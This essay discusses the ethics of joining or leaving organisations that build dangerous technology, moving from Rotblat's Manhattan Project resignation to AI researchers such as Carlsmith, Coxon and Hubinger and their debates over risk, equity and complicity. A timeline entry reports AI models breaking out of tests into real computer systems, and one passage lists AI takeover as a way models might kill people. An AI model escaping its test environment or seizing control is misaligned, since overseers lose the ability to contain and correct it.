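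Many of Rotblat's colleagues had given the same reason for joining, and he asked them why they didn't leave too. The most common answer was scientific curiosity. These scientists wanted to see whether the bomb would work, and thought the debate about using it should wait until after the test. Others argued that it would save many American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. A third group agreed that the project should have stopped, but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought these three groups together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

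He left, and the people who stayed might have described their reasons differently. Of the reasons he lists, only the one about Japan could justify building the bomb on consequentialist grounds, and that justification would have to count the Japanese dead. A deontologist would ask whether the plan needed civilians to die, as the terror bomber's does. Fear for one's career carries some weight on both accounts, especially for someone with a family, but hardly enough to justify working on a weapon that one thinks nobody should now be building.

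Rotblat's resignation had almost no influence at the time, and the scientists who stayed tested a bomb less than seven months after he sailed. Security officers had compiled a dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. He easily showed it was false, but the intelligence chief still insisted he tell nobody why he was leaving. Rotblat agreed with James Chadwick, the British physicist he had lodged with, to say he was worried about his wife in Poland. His colleagues therefore had no public example of principled refusal to follow. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist who left on moral grounds once it became clear that the Germans would fail to build a bomb.

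His later work is easier to trace. He moved into medical physics, helped set up the Atomic Scientists Association in Britain, and organised a travelling exhibition about nuclear energy. His collaboration with Bertrand Russell led to the Pugwash Conferences on the nuclear danger, and in 1995 he and the Pugwash organisation shared the Nobel Peace Prize.

Rotblat might well have campaigned against nuclear weapons even if he had stayed until August 1945, though having left probably made him more convincing. Some former colleagues who had stayed joined him at Pugwash, and other scientists formed groups after the bombing of Japan that became the Federation of American Scientists. By leaving, he also gave up any chance to object from inside. Leo Szilard, another physicist on the project, did so in July 1945, when he unsuccessfully petitioned the president to limit the bomb's use.

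Rotblat wrote that he couldn't guarantee he would act differently if a similar situation arose, and he didn't claim to have found a rule he would always follow.

### Carlsmith's case for joining

Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, in November 2025. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, much of it studying whether advanced AI might destroy humanity. In the essay announcing his move, he gave a double-digit probability that technology like Anthropic's will destroy humanity's entire future. He thought that Anthropic might cause the catastrophe, and that no one, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.

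He joined because he thought it might be the best way for him to help. His job was to work on Claude's constitution, a document about the character and behavior the model should have, and he thought his background in philosophy suited him to it. He also wanted a closer view of what he had been writing about.

Carlsmith concedes that the consequentialist argument initially weighs against joining a harmful institution, because an employee should expect, to a first approximation, to strengthen whatever the institution is already doing. But the employee's own work can push in a better direction, sometimes far enough to outweigh that effect.

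Suppose a company does 1,000 units more harm than good, and each ordinary employee makes it 0.1% more effective. Joining then adds one unit of harm. If a new employee's project prevents three units of harm, she does two units of net good. If she has overestimated the project fourfold, it prevents only 0.75 units, and she does 0.25 units of net harm. Carlsmith says such a judgement has to allow for bias, uncertainty and long-standing rules of thumb.

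He doubts that Anthropic is harmful on balance. A leading company can do useful things that outsiders can't, such as studying the most advanced models for signs of danger and publishing the results, and he thinks these outweigh Anthropic's part in speeding up the race. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. He adds that the comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing, and that he is less sure of the answer than he would like, which is an example of complex cluelessness.

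One objection to Carlsmith's own project is that most of the danger may come from AI systems that disobey their instructions, in which case better instructions won't help much. He has some sympathy with this but thinks the work is worth trying. Its effects are hard to see from outside, because an outsider can't tell which of the 84 pages now in Anthropic's constitution for Claude would be different if he hadn't joined the company.

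Carlsmith treats whether joining does good and whether it is permissible as separate questions. He doesn't try to settle the second in general, but relies on a fairly strong intuition that some people he knows, including Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez at Anthropic, are right to work on safety at AI companies. This is rather weak support, since most of us find it hard to believe that people we know and respect are doing wrong.

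A deontologist could also base an objection on Carlsmith's own view that it is wrong for any private company to have the power to endanger all of humanity. If he is right, everyone alive seems to have a claim against the company, and perhaps against those who knowingly help it. Carlsmith replies that a wiser world would forbid all such companies to build superintelligence, but it doesn't follow that Anthropic should stop alone in this one. He thinks the only viable justification for building it is that someone else will do so anyway. That is the replacement excuse, applied to a company instead of a worker. As Applbaum would point out, it justifies much more if the replacement would be worse. Carlsmith also considers whether Anthropic should act as it wants every company to act, and answers that some rivals would keep building regardless, so their choices aren't correlated with its own.

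Someone who does safety work can be complicit in a harm even though the work is meant to prevent it. A constitution is needed only if a model is built, and a better-behaved model is easier to sell. If building such models is wrong, Carlsmith is probably complicit in it, though on Lepora and Goodin's view he could still be doing the right thing.

### Endorsement, talent and pay

Carlsmith's essay covers several second-order effects of his decision to join Anthropic. People may take his joining as a sign that he trusts the company more than he does, and he wrote the essay partly to prevent that. He admits that the signal is partly accurate, since he would feel less comfortable at some of Anthropic's competitors. He also arranged to keep writing freely about AI, needing company approval only for what he writes about his work there. If he can't do as much public writing as he wants, he will count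 that as a strong reason to leave.

Anthropic also employs a large share of the people who work on AI safety. This could lead to groupthink and make them reluctant to criticise the company, and some of them might do more good elsewhere. Carlsmith calls the concern real and says he is making the problem slightly worse, but he joins anyway because he thinks Anthropic is the better place for him to do this particular job.

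Pay caused the longest argument among the commenters. One asked why Carlsmith felt comfortable accepting equity, arguing that someone who may have to judge a model unsafe shouldn't stand to lose a fortune by saying so. Carlsmith agreed the conflict of interest was real. But he would not casually turn down so much money, which he could give away or use for his family, his freedom and his own projects. He said openly that he cared about both uses. He would accept the equity for now and reconsider as he learned more about the job.

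An Anthropic employee replied that equity hardly affected their decisions, and that they had never noticed thinking about it when arguing for something that would cost the company money. Another commenter objected that people often don't notice what influences them. The employee agreed, but thought that friends, status and the pleasure of being in the know were much stronger biases. That may be true, but it means we should worry about those biases as well as equity.

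Other commenters pointed out that equity can make a warning more persuasive inside the company, because colleagues can see that the speaker would lose money too. People outside the company often suspect that talk of danger is good for business, so they find a critic with nothing to gain more credible. Another employee had made a legally binding pledge to give half their equity to charity. This resembles MacAskill's case for earning to give, though the employee's donations depend on the success of the company whose risks they would have to judge.

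### Causing deaths or taking part

In another online exchange, a commenter suspected that Anthropic was responsible for more than a million expected deaths among people now alive. The commenter argued that anyone with a non-consequentialist aversion to risking harm should therefore have a problem with working there. A 1 in 8,000 chance of killing all of the roughly 8 billion people now alive comes to a million expected deaths, so the figure doesn't require much pessimism about the company.

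A second commenter answered that this was just the paralysis argument. The first thought the objection was a bit stronger here. The second then suggested it was weaker, because most employees only take part in a process that might cause deaths, rather than causing them themselves.

The first commenter seems right about the comparison with paralysis. As far as anyone can tell, a drive to work raises nobody's risk of death, but these employees can say in advance how their work might kill people. The commenter listed three ways: Anthropic's models might kill people while taking over, thieves might steal its methods and build such models themselves, or stolen models might lead to huge wars. Still, whether the company raises the overall risk depends on what its rivals would do without it. The engineer has the same difficulty in choosing what to compare her run-off with.

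The distinction between causing and taking part helps the employees less than it seems to. It might make them accomplices instead of principals, but both Kutz and Gardner hold accomplices responsible, and a researcher's work probably contributes enough to count even on Gardner's account. The distinction matters more for how much blame each employee deserves, because a cleaner and someone who trains the models both take part but contribute very different amounts.

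### Coxon leaves and Hubinger stays

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, aged 27. He had worked for three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data, first at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces the seven posts in which he explained why he left. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. In his view, many people at OpenAI did not grasp what was at stake. Anthropic's staff did, but they believed that nobody else would act responsibly and that they therefore had to get there first. He called this a "hubristic gamble" that no private company should launch, and hoped for agreements between companies and perhaps a temporary ban on making models more capable. He ended by asking other researchers whether they should keep their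 heads down because "it's happening anyway".

The next day he told Mills (2026), in an interview for *Scoop*, that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but expected the pressure to race to make companies cut corners. He also said he had left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, though he still had equity in OpenAI. The sacrifice may have been large, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). Giving up the equity is good evidence that he was sincere, but not that his forecast is correct.

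Evan Hubinger stayed at Anthropic, where he leads research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, but he replied that Coxon was right about the danger. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best", but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there and also stayed, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more worried.

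Stanciuc suggests that Hubinger accepts the reasoning Coxon rejected, that stopping would hand the lead to whoever worries least. Hubinger didn't give that as his reason, and the difference between their jobs may better explain their choices. Coxon's work made models more capable. If he was right about the race, his work contributed to something he thought harmful and did little to offset the harm. Hubinger works on a problem both men consider unsolved, and he may need access to the most advanced models to do it. A consequentialist who shares their fears could consistently advise Coxon to leave and Hubinger to stay.

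That doesn't show that Hubinger's choice is right. His reputation may reassure people about a company that he says has no plan, and his successes may help it move faster. Speaking openly makes the reassurance less of a problem. A deontologist would credit him with honesty towards the people at risk, but honesty doesn't release anyone from a duty not to take part. If the work imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it, Hubinger has to show that he is protecting them and not only serving the company. He would also have to use whatever influence he has, as Christensen says a country must when it sells arms in order to gain a restraining influence over the buyer.

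A person who resigns may still have duties arising from the job. If Coxon's years of research added to the danger, Ross would say he owes some reparation, which could include warning the public.

Objecting from inside can put an employee's job at risk. Huo (2026), in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, reports that three workers say OpenAI fired them for speaking up about safety, while the company says they mishandled sensitive information. If the workers are right, the case shows that a researcher can't assume staying will preserve her influence, but it doesn't support that conclusion if the company is right.

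### Eight people who left

On 5 October 2026, New York Magazine published interviews with eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026) retells them in Chinese. In this retelling, Coxon describes his decision in four steps: he didn't want to take part, so he would resign, then he would more or less tell everyone, and after that he had no idea. The first step doesn't depend on predicting what leaving would achieve. Coxon also understood why people stay, because watching the next model being trained made him feel less powerless.

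Jeff Wu, who worked at OpenAI for six years and then at Anthropic, thought the two companies had both decided to keep building AI, but had reached that conclusion from opposite directions. In his view, OpenAI stressed the benefits of AI and so played down the most extreme risks, while Anthropic stressed the risks and needed to believe that its competitors were evil.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who did governance research at OpenAI until 2024, called the usual argument for staying a kind of moral debt. A company does something dangerous now to gain power and credibility, and promises to use them for good later. As long as competitors keep going, it can always put off keeping that promise. This is a strong objection to any plan whose harms come first, and it also applies to Sophie's future donations. Carlsmith shares part of the worry, since he distrusts hopes that depend on Anthropic doing good at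 a crippling cost to its business. But some such promises are kept, and an employee could set a date by which she expects to see the good.

Kokotajlo had also tried to change OpenAI from inside. He found that its leaders listened and agreed, but then did nothing. When he left, the company said he could keep his vested equity only if he promised not to disparage it. He refused to sign, but eventually kept the equity.

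Some left for reasons other than fear of extinction, such as objections to military work. Pamela Mishkin, who had led economic research at OpenAI, was concerned about job losses and wanted the transition to be gentler on people. Miles Brundage, who had led policy research there, founded an organisation to audit AI companies because he thought they shouldn't audit themselves. For a consequentialist, what these people do next matters at least as much as the jobs they left vacant. All eight interviewees had left, so their interviews are poor evidence of how much people can achieve by staying.

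### How much to credit to one resignation

Coxon's posts drew far more attention than earlier warnings. Fortune (2026) reports that they received more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for a nearly identical post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, and about a million for Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026.

| When (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
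| July | More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies call for tools to slow automated AI development |
| Summer | OpenAI and Anthropic disclose that their models broke out of tests and into real computer systems |
| The weekend before the resignation | OpenAI publishes several worried blog posts |
| 8 September, hours earlier | An OpenAI vice-president asks publicly whether things are moving too fast |
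| 8 September | Coxon resigns |
| 9 September | Senator Bernie Sanders says he will soon introduce a bill to pause AI development |
| By 13 September | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he mostly agrees with Coxon, and publishes a plan to keep building |
| Early October | David Robinson resigns from OpenAI's safety team |

Sanders's announcement of a bill, reported in *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026), is the clearest reaction to Coxon, because the senator said he agreed with Coxon. But Sanders had already called for AI regulation, and the announcement doesn't mean the bill will pass. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) describes Amodei's reply, which suggests that the posts changed what the company said more than what it did. Robinson also resigned, and he argued that AI laboratories should run like nuclear plants, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style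 safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). No evidence shows that he left because Coxon had.

*The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) says that Coxon's posts brought the subject to the centre of conversation, but Newton had written about OpenAI's warnings just before. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) relays CNN's report of the vice-president's doubts, which came earlier the same day. Researchers were also pressing for change inside the companies, and *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) called this a rebellion led by elite researchers.

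All this helped Coxon, but that alone is no reason to subtract it from the difference he made. Even with those conditions in place, he would have made the whole difference if nobody else would have started the debate. In September 2026, though, several people were doing things that could have started it. If another insider would have set off the same debate a week later, Coxon's posts mainly brought it forward by a week. If the others would have gone as unnoticed as Sharma did, he may have made a very large difference. We can't observe how the month would have gone without him, so we can't know which is true.

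Researchers could measure smaller effects, for instance by comparing resignations and job applications at each company before and after 8 September. Even those figures would be hard to interpret, because the summer's incidents and the approaching share sale gave employees other reasons to leave or stay.
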